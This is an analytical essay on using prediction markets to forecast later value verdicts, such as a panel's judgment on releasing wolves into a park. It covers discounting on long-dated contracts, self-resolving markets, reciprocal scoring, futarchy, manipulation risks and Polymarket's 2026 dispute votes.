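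Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed "virtual moderation", which uses a machine-learning model where Abramowicz would use a market. The moderator rules on a small number of comments. The model learns to predict those rulings, mainly from readers' votes, and the site uses its predictions to show or hide every other comment. Votes are evidence of how the moderator would rule, so their total does not matter. A reader who nearly always agrees with the moderator gets a lot of weight, and one who reliably disagrees is just as informative, because the model can count their votes in reverse.

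Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor to LessWrong, found a way to attack it. The attacker opens several fake accounts and finds or writes comments that the moderator is sure to hide. The accounts vote on these comments in a fixed pattern, with the first always voting up, the second always voting down, and so on. The model learns to associate this pattern with hiding. The attacker can then get any comment he dislikes hidden by having the accounts vote on it in the same pattern.

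Christiano replied that the attack could not make the model's predictions much worse on average, because the attacker has to give many correct signals to earn enough influence for a false one to matter. If the fake accounts flag a thousand pieces of real spam and then hide one good comment, the forum is arguably better off. But he conceded that the scheme gives attackers a new reason to write junk, and that the most useful junk for them is the kind only a careful reader would recognise. An attacker with a text generator could also produce so much junk that ordinary readers stop voting, leaving the model to learn only from the fake accounts.

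*Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (Dai 2016) pairs the scheme with an earlier idea of Buterin's, in which people bet on what moderators would decide. The model sets the opening odds on each comment. Readers who think the model is wrong can bet against it, and the moderators review the comments on which the model and the bettors disagree most. Commenters must also bet that the moderators would approve of their comments, and this bet works like a refundable deposit. Christiano thought the deposit was what fixed the security problem, but one reader predicted that it would also drive away most contributors.

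The size of the deposit depends on the same arithmetic as the audit. If commenters put down 50 cents and moderators review one comment in a hundred at random, an attacker who posts a thousand pieces of junk loses about $5. The attacker loses more under Dai's variant because junk that gets past the model attracts bets against it, and those bets bring it to a moderator. If moderators review half the junk, the attacker loses $250. The odds can also settle most cases without review, since readers have no reason to bet against a model that is plainly right.

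Later systems use parts of this design. *Venire* (2024) predicts how each member of a team of Reddit moderators would rule on a case, and when it expects them to disagree, it recommends sending the case to several of them for a vote. It involves no betting, but it directs the moderators' time to cases where a single moderator's verdict would be least reliable. *LLMs for online discussion moderation* suggests letting a language model screen comments first and giving writers a limited right to overrule it. A writer whose comment the model rejects could post it anyway by betting, in effect, that a human moderator would side with the writer.

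## Paying traders when the verdict is years away

A forum's moderators can rule on a comment within hours, but the residents who settle the wolf contract will vote five years after the decision, and Abramowicz suggested waiting about a decade for some verdicts. A random audit soon frees the money staked on most questions, but traders on the questions picked for audit still have to wait for the verdict, while their money could be earning a return elsewhere.

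### Why traders leave wrong prices alone

Suppose a contract settles in ten years and a trader can earn 5 percent a year on other investments. A dollar in ten years is worth d = 1/1.05¹⁰ dollars to her today, or about 61 cents. If she believes the chance of a yes is p, a yes contract is worth pd to her, and she buys only below that price. A no contract is worth (1 − p)d and costs a dollar minus the yes price, so she buys it only when the yes price is above 1 − (1 − p)d. With p = 0.90, her limits are 55 and 94 cents. She doesn't trade at any price in between, even at 60 cents, which is 30 points below her own estimate.

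This no-trade range is always 1 − d wide, but it is not centered on her belief. It extends p(1 − d) below her belief and (1 − p)(1 − d) above it, or 35 points below and 4 above in this case.

The range matters a great deal when an automated market maker sets the opening price. If it opens at 50 cents and every trader believes the chance is 70 percent, nobody trades, because they would buy only below 43 cents and sell only above 82 cents. They start buying only if they put the chance above 81 percent, and if they put it at 90 percent, they stop when the price reaches 55 cents. A sponsor who knows what return traders require can sometimes infer their estimate from the price. If buyers raised the price from 50 to 55 cents and then stopped, dividing 0.55 by 0.614 gives their estimate of 90 percent. If the price never moved, their estimate could be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

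When traders disagree, as they usually do, the wait pushes the price towards 50 cents. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which traders the wait deters. Suppose the price is 80 cents and traders want a 10 percent return by settlement. Buyers then need to believe the chance is above 88 percent, while sellers need to believe it is below 78 percent. Most of those who drop out are would-be buyers, so the price falls for most plausible spreads of opinion. By the same reasoning, a price below 50 cents rises.

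### The risk that nobody will pay

A trader must also consider whether the exchange, the judge and the question will last. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the exchange fails and loses the stakes, her discount factor over ten years drops from 0.614 to 0.502, and her limits widen to 45 and 95 cents. A cancelled contract that returns her money is less harmful because she loses only the use of the money.

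The damage is greater when the chance of payment depends on the answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. An adviser who can collect a fee only if the firm survives does best by saying the risk is zero.

The wolf contract could have a milder form of this problem. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the wolves do well and the panel approves, and a 30 percent chance that they do badly and it disapproves. Suppose also that in half of the bad cases voters abolish the park authority, and the contract lapses with a refund. Traders will ignore the cases in which they get their money back, so even without discounting they will pay 0.70/0.85, or 82 cents, although the chance of approval is only 70 percent. The authority can avoid this by placing the stakes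 and the hearing budget with an independent trustee, who would convene the panel even if the authority were abolished.

### What happened to long-dated prices

Page and Clemen tested their model on 1,787 Intrade markets with more than 500,000 trades. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3 percent of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4 percent of the time. For political events the figures were 10.9 and 92.8 percent. As the model predicts, the gap between prices and actual frequencies was larger when a contract had more than 100 days left to run.

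But the markets lasted only 205 days on average. At 5 percent a year, a wait that long should lower the price of an 87 percent chance by about two cents, and the actual gap was seven. For the wait to explain the whole gap, traders would have to require a return of at least 17 percent a year. Page and Clemen thought some might, since a skilled trader who expects to make 2 percent on each trade would make more than 10 percent after five. They also found people buying at extreme prices when, according to their model, nobody seeking a profit should have. They suggested that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence how the public interpreted the price. A sponsor who asks a contentious moral question might attract many traders who want that influence.

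Newer data show the same tendency. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and estimated the factor by which the log odds implied by a price must be multiplied to match what happened. A factor of 1 means that prices match outcomes, and a higher factor means that prices are too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi the average rose from 0.99 in the last hour of trading to 1.32 more than a month before the close. For political contracts more than a month out it was 1.73, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of roughly 81 percent. Again, the wait for payment does not easily explain the pattern, because political prices needed a factor of 1.34 even in the last hour, when traders' money is tied up only briefly, and entertainment prices needed no correction more than a month ahead.

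In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) tried to isolate the return traders require for waiting by studying Polymarket contracts whose outcomes were almost certain. One was on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months a "no" share cost about 96 cents, so a buyer stood to gain 4.2 percent by locking up money for most of a year. From many such contracts, they inferred that traders required an average return of 3 to 7 percent a year, depending on the estimation method. Near-certain contracts were more underpriced the longer they had to run, and correcting for the required return removed 48 to 88 percent of that pattern. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because it excludes contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which nobody could have identified in advance.

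Correcting for the wait improved accuracy only slightly overall. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.032 for prices less than 30 days from settlement and 0.107 for prices more than 180 days from it. The correction improved the second figure by less than 1 percent. Distant events are harder to forecast, even when traders are paid to wait.

None of this evidence covers a ten-year contract. Le's data on Kalshi trades begin in July 2021, and the longest market in Page and Clemen's data ran for less than two years. A required return of 5 percent looks reasonable for traders willing to wait, but too low for the most active traders, who may be the best informed.

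### Interest on the stakes

The obvious remedy is to pay interest. Suppose the exchange puts the dollar it holds for each pair of contracts in safe bonds at 4 percent and pays the winner the dollar plus the interest. The trader who requires 5 percent then loses only the difference between the two rates, and her discount factor over ten years becomes (1.04/1.05)¹⁰, or 0.909. The table gives the prices at which she would not trade if she believed yes had a 90 percent chance.

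| Years to the verdict | No interest | 4 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 to 92 cents | 86 to 90 cents |
| 10 | 55 to 94 cents | 82 to 91 cents |
| 30 | 21 to 98 cents | 68 to 92 cents |

Interest therefore solves most of the problem for the wolf contract, but much of the problem remains for a survey of opinion thirty years from now. Interest also doesn't attract people who have better uses for their money. Someone who requires a 10 percent annual return would still ignore every price from 51 to 94 cents on a ten-year contract that paid 4 percent interest. This may be why the distortion persisted on Intrade, which paid interest only at bank rates and only on balances above $20,000.

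Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket began paying it on selected contracts in September 2025. It is too soon to measure the effect on contracts that run for several years, so Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated such markets with language models as traders. Maresca gave the traders the same information whether the contract settled in four days or in two years. The longer wait made prices less accurate by only 0.72 percentage points, while an extension of an earlier theoretical model predicted about 6. Interest removed about 83 percent of the loss in accuracy. It also raised the share of traders' wealth invested in the market from 17 to 62 percent, close to the 75 percent in the four-day markets.

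The rise in participation is probably the more useful finding, since a market with few traders also gathers less information. The pricing error may be small partly because the traders were language models. Maresca cites evidence that markets of language models behave more like textbook markets than human ones do, and programs don't lose interest in a contract or need the money for something else before it settles.

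Kalshi and Polymarket pay interest on a position's current value, so someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price drop to 25 cents earns interest on $250, although she gave up the use of $500. Polymarket's flat 4 percent also lets a trader collect the reward without forecasting anything, by buying both sides of the same question, which is sure to return the stake. Gebele and Matthes point out that this safe return might make traders demand a higher return for holding contracts that don't qualify.

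An exchange can sometimes return traders' money early at no cost. Suppose the authority runs contracts on which of three valleys a later panel will call the best place to release wolves. Someone who holds a "no" contract on each of the first two valleys is sure to receive at least a dollar, because only one valley can win. The exchange can pay her that dollar at once and replace her two contracts with a "yes" contract on the third valley. The dollar and the new contract are together worth exactly what she held before. Polymarket allows this swap in some markets with several outcomes, and Gebele and Matthes found that the prices of near-certain outcomes stayed closer to a dollar in those markets.

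### Index funds and earlier verdicts

The exchange can hold the stakes in an index fund, which tracks the whole stock market, to attract people who would otherwise own stocks. The contract then pays one share of the fund if the verdict is yes. A trader who would have held the fund anyway gives up nothing by waiting, so her discount factor, measured in fund shares, is 1. If she believes a yes has a 90 percent chance, she buys at prices below 0.90 of a share and sells at prices above that.

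The drawback is that the verdict may be related to the stock market. Suppose a contract pays one share if a later panel approves of heavy government borrowing, and a boom and a slump are equally likely. In a boom, a share is worth $2 and the panel has an 80 percent chance of approving. In a slump, a share is worth $1 and the chance is 40 percent. The overall chance of approval is 60 percent, but a trader who is indifferent to risk will pay two thirds of a share for the contract, because it tends to pay when shares are valuable. Traders who value money more in a slump will pay less than that, so the size of the error depends on the traders and can't simply be subtracted. A verdict on wolves has little to do with share prices, so an index fund would suit it well if traders can tolerate the ups and downs.

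The sponsor can also shorten the average wait by holding the hearings at a random date. If the panel is equally likely to meet at the end of any year from the first to the tenth, the average discount factor at 5 percent a year rises from 0.614 to 0.772. A trader who thought a yes 90 percent likely at every date would not trade at prices between 69 and 92 cents. An unpredictable date also makes it harder to time a publicity campaign for the week of the vote.

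The drawback is that an early panel judges before much has happened. Suppose the chance of approval would be 45 percent in the first year and rise by five points a year to 90 percent in the tenth, as farmers learn to protect their flocks. Even without discounting, the contract is worth only the average, 67.5 cents, which is a poor guide to what people will think after ten years. The sponsor can make later dates more likely, but traders would then wait longer, on average, to be paid.

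The lottery that decides whether to hold hearings should take place immediately, as in Abramowicz's procedure, no matter when the hearings would be held. Suppose a sponsor will judge one question in ten, but waits ten years to say which and then refunds the stakes on the others without interest. A trader who thinks a yes is 90 percent likely will pay only 12 cents for it, because there is a 90 percent chance that she will just get her money back after a decade.

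### Selling to the next trader

Traders don't have to hold their contracts to the end. If a trader buys at 60 cents and her evidence convinces everyone else within a year, she can sell at 70 cents and make about 17 percent. Resale rewards people for finding evidence that others will soon accept, however far off the verdict is.

It also rewards them for predicting anything else that others will soon accept. Suppose she expects a frightening documentary about wolves to lower the price to 40 cents next spring. She should sell now and buy back then, even if she thinks the film is nonsense and the residents will have forgotten it by the time they vote. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared this kind of investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose.

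Traders who are willing to wait for the verdict limit how far such guessing can move the price. On a ten-year contract that pays no interest, those who believe the chance is 90 percent will buy if the price falls below 55 cents and sell if it rises above 94 cents. Between those prices they don't trade, and the price can follow rumour and fashion. Paying interest narrows this range, so it also makes resale prices more trustworthy.

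The blogger Scott Alexander considered making the short-term bets explicit. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post, he imagined a market on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Few people would lock up money for eighty years, so today's market would pay out in five years, based on the price of a second market at that time. The second would pay out based on the price of a third, and so on until the last market paid out based on the actual result.

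Alexander saw that ordinary resale already does much of this, but thought that a chain could make small corrections profitable. Someone who knows that a 50 percent price should be 52 gains only 4 percent by buying and waiting five years for others to notice. He suggested offering bets such as whether the later price will fall between 50 and 55, where a trader who is right could double her money. But prices also move for other reasons. If the price typically drifts by ten points over five years, a trader who knows the true figure should put the chance of it landing between 50 and 55 at 19.7 percent instead of 19.1, an expected gain of 3 percent. A simpler bet that the price will end up above 50 has an expected gain of about 16 percent over the five years, or only 3 percent a year.

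He also thought that a chain could work even if people doubted that the exchange would survive to run the last market, since that would be a problem for later traders. But the doubt affects earlier traders too. If traders in 2090 have no real outcome to forecast, they can only forecast one another, and traders in 2085 and today can foresee this.

### Paying on the last report

A self-resolving market pays traders without using the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a version in which traders wait for a later trader who has seen more information than they have, which might take an afternoon.

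1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and gives a probability once.
2. After every report, the sponsor draws lots to decide whether to stop. With a 2 percent chance each time, the market will average 50 reports.
3. When it stops, the last report takes the place of the outcome. The sponsor pays earlier traders according to how much each one improved on the report before, measured against the last report.
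4. The last few traders, say ten, have nobody far enough after them to be measured against, so the sponsor pays them a flat fee.

No trader knows when she arrives whether she will be among the last few. With these numbers, each trader has an 82 percent chance that the market will continue for at least ten more reports and that her own report will count.

The payment is the logarithmic rule from the ordinary market, with the last report in place of a yes or no. If the earlier report was q₀, hers is q and the last is r, her score is

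r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose the earlier report was 0.5, a trader reports 0.7, and the last trader reports 0.8. Her score is 0.8 × ln(1.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.6) = 0.269 − 0.102 = 0.167. At $1,000 a point, she earns $167. She would have earned $193 by reporting 0.8 and $148 by reporting 0.9, so her best report is the one she expects the last trader to make. If the last trader had reported 0.4, she would have owed $172.

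Paying a trader according to the next report would be simpler, but it could reward lying. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 0.50. The first trader's private evidence will lead her to either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second trader knows almost nothing. If the evidence points to 0.49 and the first trader reports that, the second trader stays close to 0.49 and the first earns practically nothing. If she instead pretends to have the stronger evidence and reports 0.99, the second trader believes her and repeats it, and she scores about 0.64.

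Later traders with their own evidence gradually reduce the effect of such a lie, so the market places other traders between each trader and the one who determines her pay. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a trader's expectation of the last report can differ from her own honest belief. The limit shrinks by a constant factor with each extra trader in between. If each trader's private evidence points the right way 70 percent of the time, 45 traders are enough to bring the limit below one percentage point. At 60 percent, the formula gives 149. These are worst-case figures and fewer traders may be enough, but a sponsor with a dozen traders and weak evidence can't rely on the proof.

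With a long enough gap, honest reporting is an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Another equilibrium is for everyone to repeat the opening number, but then nobody improves on it and nearly all the scores are zero, so traders have little reason to do this. They could also all swap yes and no, and the payments would be the same. Srinivasan and colleagues reasonably dismiss the swap as too hard to coordinate, but it shows that the payment formula doesn't depend on what the question means.

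### Whether the proof covers a question of value

The proof assumes that traders are rational, don't mind risk and know this about one another. They must also share a common prior, meaning they would all give the same probability if they had the same evidence. Each possible piece of private evidence must lead to a different report, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones saw. The pieces of evidence must be independent conditional on the true answer, and none may be too weak or too decisive.

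Residents who argue about wolves don't share a common prior. When a farmer reports 20 percent, the birdwatcher who reports next can't tell whether he has learned something about dead sheep or has never liked wolves. Her estimate will be too low if she treats his dislike as evidence, but ignoring him would lose anything he has learned.

The assumption that traders' information is independent is just as doubtful. Suppose five traders have all read the same survey, which alone would justify a forecast of 70 percent. If each treats the earlier reports as separate evidence and adds the survey again, they will reach 98.6 percent. Traders in an ordinary market can make the same mistake, but they eventually lose money for it when the verdict arrives. In a self-resolving market, the last trader may well have read the survey too, and the others will then profit from counting it repeatedly.

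The proof also assumes that the evidence is about a true answer. A question of fact has one, even if nobody will ever see it. On a question of value, traders' private impressions may instead reflect some other shared influence, such as what it is currently respectable to say about wolves. These traders could meet every mathematical condition and still converge on respectable opinion.

Srinivasan and colleagues mention that the sponsor can put people it trusts at the end of the market. If those people studied the evidence and heard both sides before reporting, earlier traders would have a reason to predict a considered judgment. But the trusted group would then be a small panel, and the sponsor would have to pay for its hearings.

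### Teams that forecast each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues use a reference that is easier to explain. They divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Forecasters who expect everyone else to work hard and report honestly do best by doing the same.

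Forecasters who are paid only for agreeing with each other might also all do little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious study, and in each case nobody would gain by changing her answer alone. If the others know that one forecaster always does the serious study, the first two outcomes are ruled out, provided that everyone who does that study expects to reach the same answer.

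Private knowledge is harder to protect. In Lehmann's example, someone must label a photograph to match a stranger's label. She recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because the stranger probably won't know the species. Large teams reduce this danger. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent. Forecasters may also adjust to a bias they expect in the other team, or arrange their answers with a friend on it. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing people with proven records and keeping the teams anonymous.

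Their main experiment had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as COVID cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes based on what happened. A second competed to match the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. A third knew that nobody would score its forecasts. On the main measure, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The group predicting the experts did as well as the group predicting events, and both did better than the group with no incentive. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's confidence, the group predicting events did slightly better than the one predicting the experts.

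The superforecasters were competing on real outcomes, so, as Lehmann points out, this wasn't a test of two teams predicting each other. People who had to match the superforecasters could reasonably treat the panel as a stand-in for the truth, but moral questions have no superforecasters whose past answers turned out to be right.

Karger and colleagues then had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID. The teams gave similar estimates. Alexander compared these with the study he thought best on the subject and found their ranking of the policies broadly sensible. He added that he wouldn't be too impressed by a perfect match, because the forecasters might have found the same study. Two teams could likewise agree on a moral question because both relied on one persuasive essay.

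Lehmann's review of more than 25 methods for questions without a checkable answer calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak", largely because participants struggle to understand how their answers affect their pay. A later study of unlikely events found that scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against outcomes. In a study of Australian box-office revenue, people who had to guess the median guess did better than chance but much worse than when they predicted outcomes directly, although the two sets of questions were different. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to run experiments on their own market.

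These results are encouraging enough for the methods' main purpose, forecasting facts that nobody can check in time. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for such long-range questions. We can't tell from the experiments whether people paid to match one another would predict a change of mind caused by days of hearings.

### What an occasional real verdict adds

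A market with no verdict measures where its traders' opinions are heading. That may be a form of reflection if the traders read the evidence and take one another's arguments seriously. But the sponsor pays them just as much for converging on a fashionable opinion, and it cannot tell from its records which has happened.

A random audit can change this because, as Lehmann notes, a scoring rule remains proper even if the sponsor applies it only some of the time. People will give honest forecasts of whether ten experiments would replicate if they know that somebody will repeat one of them, chosen at random, and pay them according to how accurate their forecast for it was.

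Settling one question in ten by a real verdict works only if the other nine pay nothing that depends on the forecast. Suppose a sponsor, to pay traders quickly, settles those nine by the last trader's report. A trader thinks the panel would say yes with 90 percent probability but expects the last trader to say 60. Her best report is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 60, or 63 percent, which is three points higher than if no question got a verdict. If she expects the others to reason the same way and say 63, she should say about 66. Traders who shared her view of the panel and repeated this reasoning indefinitely would converge on 90, but most people would probably stop after a step or two.

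The ten-year wait further reduces the verdict's influence on her answer. With a discount factor of 0.614, a one-in-ten chance of a verdict has only about 6 percent of the weight in her decision. If the sponsor pays about fifteen times as much on questions that get a verdict, the verdict and the last report count equally, and her first answer rises to 75 percent. This also raises the potential losses on the audited questions, so it suits large traders better than small ones.

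The audited questions also let the sponsor check last reports against real verdicts, just as it would check a stored AI model.

None of this is necessary for the wolf contract. Over five years, with stakes that earn 4 percent a year, a trader who believes the chance is 64 percent and requires a 5 percent annual return will buy below 61 cents and sell above 66. The authority can invest the stakes in bonds, let traders resell their contracts and wait for its panels. A self-resolving market makes more sense for a sponsor with hundreds of questions whose verdicts are thirty years away, provided the sponsor sends a few randomly chosen questions to a real panel much sooner and tells traders about this before trading opens.

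## Acting on the price and keeping the verdict independent

Suppose the wolf contract trades at 64 cents on the day the park authority has to decide. The authority may have promised to release the wolves if the price is above 50 cents, or it may have said it would treat the price as advice. A promise stops officials from ignoring forecasts they dislike and gives people who care about wolves a reason to trade, but it also gives people a reason to manipulate the price.

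Manipulation can be cheap. Suppose informed traders have left the price at 40 cents, the authority has promised to follow the price, and a hotel owner wants wolves in the area because they would attract visitors. If the automated market maker has b = $10,000, she can raise the price to 60 cents by buying about 8,100 contracts for $4,055. If 40 cents was right, the contracts will pay her $3,244 on average, so she can expect to lose about $811 to get the decision she wants. Other traders can expect to earn the same $811 by pushing the price back, but they may not notice in time if the question gets little attention. The authority can give them more time to respond by using the average price over the last week. A random audit makes manipulation even cheaper unless the sponsor raises b to match, because the hotel owner would usually get her money back.

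If the price is only advice, officials can discount a sudden jump on the last afternoon. But they will also rely on information that traders don't have, and traders who expect this will account for it in the prices they offer.

### Futarchy and predictocracy

Hanson and Abramowicz have both imagined governments that bind themselves to market prices, but they disagree about what the markets should forecast. Under Hanson's futarchy, traders forecast the legislature's measure of national welfare, such as GDP plus whatever else people value, once assuming a bill passes and once assuming it fails. The bill becomes law if the first forecast is higher. Under Abramowicz's predictocracy, traders forecast whether later judges will approve of the bill. Abramowicz meant predictocracy as a thought experiment. He would keep ordinary republican government and use both kinds of market within it.

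His main complaint about futarchy is that most bills have effects too small to show up in a national measure. Suppose a bill would raise welfare by 0.01 percent, and random trading leaves the forecasts of welfare with and without the bill each off by about 0.5 percent. The forecast with the bill will then be the higher one only about 51 percent of the time. He also thought futarchy's subsidies would be poorly targeted. A contract on whether later judges will approve of one particular bill avoids the first problem, because the bill's effects don't have to stand out from everything else that happens to the economy.

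Hanson answered that democracies already make enormous errors about what their laws will do, and that later judges may repeat some of these errors. Traders would have to forecast the judges' errors under predictocracy, but could profit by correcting them under futarchy. Abramowicz accepted this, but pointed out that, as Hanson acknowledged, a legislature may define welfare badly. He saw no way to tell in advance which problem would do more harm.

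Abramowicz proposed a test case in which one market forecasts that a policy will raise the legislature's measure of welfare, and another forecasts that people some years later will think the policy was a bad idea. He would tentatively guess that traders in the second market have seen something the measure leaves out. He expected Hanson to guess instead that the later judges will overlook a real benefit.

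The park authority could test which explanation fits its case. Suppose the wolf contract trades at 30 cents even though traders expect wolves to raise an index of local income and safety, mainly because drivers will hit fewer deer. The authority then announces that auditors will give the panel the collision figures. If the price jumps to 60 cents, traders had expected the panel to overlook the collisions, as Hanson would suspect. If it stays at 30, they probably expect residents to hear about the collisions and disapprove anyway. The index may then omit something that matters to residents, such as whether they are afraid to let their children walk home at dusk.

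### Contracts that count only if the policy goes ahead

A conditional market refunds all trades if nobody adopts the policy, so its price reflects only the situations in which somebody adopts it. Those situations may differ from the rest for reasons other than the policy itself.

Critics of futarchy use the example of a company that may fire its chief executive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the company is in trouble. The board would fire her 80 percent of the time if it is, and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. Firing her would raise revenue either way, from $40 million to $50 million if the company is in trouble and from $100 million to $102 million if it isn't. But most firings would happen in a troubled company, so traders will forecast revenue of about $69 million if the board fires her and about $99 million if it keeps her. A board that took the difference between these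 forecasts as the effect of firing her would keep her.

Defenders of futarchy reply that this happens only because the board knows things that traders don't. If the price alone decides, traders learn nothing new from the firing, and both forecasts start from the same evidence. They are right as long as no important news arrives between the trade and the decision. Suppose a deer survey due next month is equally likely to put the chance that residents later approve of the wolves at 90 or 30 percent. The chance today is 60 percent, but the authority will release the wolves only if the price is above 50 cents after the survey, and will otherwise refund all trades, so the contract is already worth 90 cents. A campaigner could raise the price of a favourite project just by promising important news before the decision. The authority can prevent this by using only prices from after the last scheduled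 news.

A more thorough remedy is to occasionally decide by lottery, and to count only the trades on those occasions. The decision then carries no information about anything else. But the authority would sometimes have to release wolves into a valley where everyone expected a disaster. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often cannot commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random.

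The wolf contract refunds everyone if the authority never releases any wolves, so all of this applies to it. The authority could drop the refund and have the panel say, in either case, whether releasing wolves was or would have been right. The panel would then give a verdict whether or not wolves were released, and nobody would have to compare two conditional forecasts. But the panel would have seen only one outcome and would have to imagine the other, either five years of uncontrolled deer or five years with wolves.

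Acting on the price can make more than one price correct. Suppose that 70 percent of residents would endorse releasing wolves after living with them for five years, but only 40 percent would endorse it after five years without them. The contract pays the share who say yes, and the authority has promised to release the wolves if the price is above 50 cents. A price of 70 cents would lead to a release, a price of 40 cents would prevent one, and either would prove accurate. Whoever moves the price first may therefore decide whether the wolves are released. If most residents would instead regret either decision, with 40 percent endorsing a release that had happened and 70 percent endorsing one that had not, no price above or below 50 cents would be accurate.

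The authority can check for this by running one contract for each path. If both prices are above 50 cents, or both are below, the choice of path doesn't affect which option residents will endorse. If the prices are 70 and 40 cents, residents will probably endorse whatever the authority does, so it must decide on other grounds. Because both contracts are conditional, it should publish its own surveys before it takes either price.

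For a one-off decision like this, treating the price as advice seems better than making a binding promise to follow it. The authority could say before trading opens that it will follow the average price over the last week of trading unless it publishes its reasons not to.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasters may also steer a decision to improve their own scores. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. Patients of one type have a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. A forecaster who predicts 90 percent triggers the care and gets an expected Brier score of 0.65 (lower is better). The forecaster gets the best expected score, 0.13, by predicting exactly 70 percent, the highest prediction at which the unit withholds the care.

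The unit could ask for two forecasts of the chance of death, one with extra care and one without. An honest forecaster would say 20 percent with the care and 90 percent without it. The unit would then provide the care, and the forecaster's expected score would be 0.16. A dishonest forecaster could say that patients are even more likely to die with the care. The unit would then withhold it, nobody would test the false forecast, and the true forecast of 90 percent would earn a better expected score of 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts from a single expert.

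Hudson shows that using two or more experts can solve the problem if each is paid her own score minus the average of the others' scores. An expert who steers the unit towards a more predictable option raises everyone's score equally, so she gains nothing. The main proof assumes that all the experts know the true chances, which is unlikely in the wolf case.

Traders in conditional markets have a similar motive to steer the decision. Suppose the authority is choosing between two valleys, and a trader has found an underpriced contract on the northern one. She loses her expected profit if the authority chooses the southern valley, so she has a reason to argue against it, whatever she believes about it.

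### Judges who follow the price and people who lobby them

Members of the panel may hear that the contract traded at 64 cents and take this for expert opinion. Let s be the chance of a yes if the panel never learns the price, and w the weight it gives to a price p. The chance of a yes is then

(1 − w)s + wp.

Suppose s is 40 percent and w is 0.8, and the hotel owner has pushed the price up to 60 cents. The chance of a yes rises to 56 percent. A trader who sells at 60 now expects to gain only 4 cents a contract instead of 20, so she has much less reason to correct the price. If w were 1, every price would prove accurate. The sponsor cannot detect the judges' deference by comparing prices with verdicts, because deference makes the two match.

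Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of giving two panels the same evidence and showing only one of them the price.

The effect of lobbying is more disputed. Abramowicz expected later judges to face less political pressure than officials do, because the policy is already in place when they rule. Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed *Predictocracy* on his blog, was less optimistic. He argued that while the market is open, an interest group can promise to campaign for a favourable verdict years later. If traders believe the promise, the price rises and the group gets its policy. McCluskey granted that the group has less reason to pay for the campaign once it has what it wanted, which makes the promise harder to believe. But he thought the interest group would effectively control the judge in many cases.

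Traders, unlike interest groups, have money at stake until the verdict. If each contract pays $1 times the share of a 25-person panel who say yes, a trader with 50,000 contracts makes $2,000 by persuading one member to switch from no to yes. If each contract instead pays $1 only when a majority says yes, and the panel is split 13 to 12 against, the same switch makes her $50,000. A trader who brings the panel a sound argument serves the purpose of the hearings, but she has no reason to mention the argument's weaknesses.

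### Polymarket's disputes in 2026

On Polymarket, traders can contact the people who decide a disputed market, or be among them. After two challenges to a proposed outcome, holders of the UMA token debate the question on the chat service Discord and vote on it over two to four days, while trading continues. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. In *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) counted 354 such votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Polymarket replied that only 0.21 percent of its markets had needed a vote over the past year.

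One of the largest disputes concerned a contract on a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran, with a deadline of June 15, 2026. In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum that declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations, but also gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that the deal had to state that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or clearly signal a lasting end to them. Two days after the deadline, President Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, the United States would go back to dropping bombs. The token holders still voted yes, and the contract paid out on that basis. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* put trading at $177 million on the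 June 15 contract and $479 million across all the deadlines. Losing traders also objected that nobody formally signed anything until June 17.

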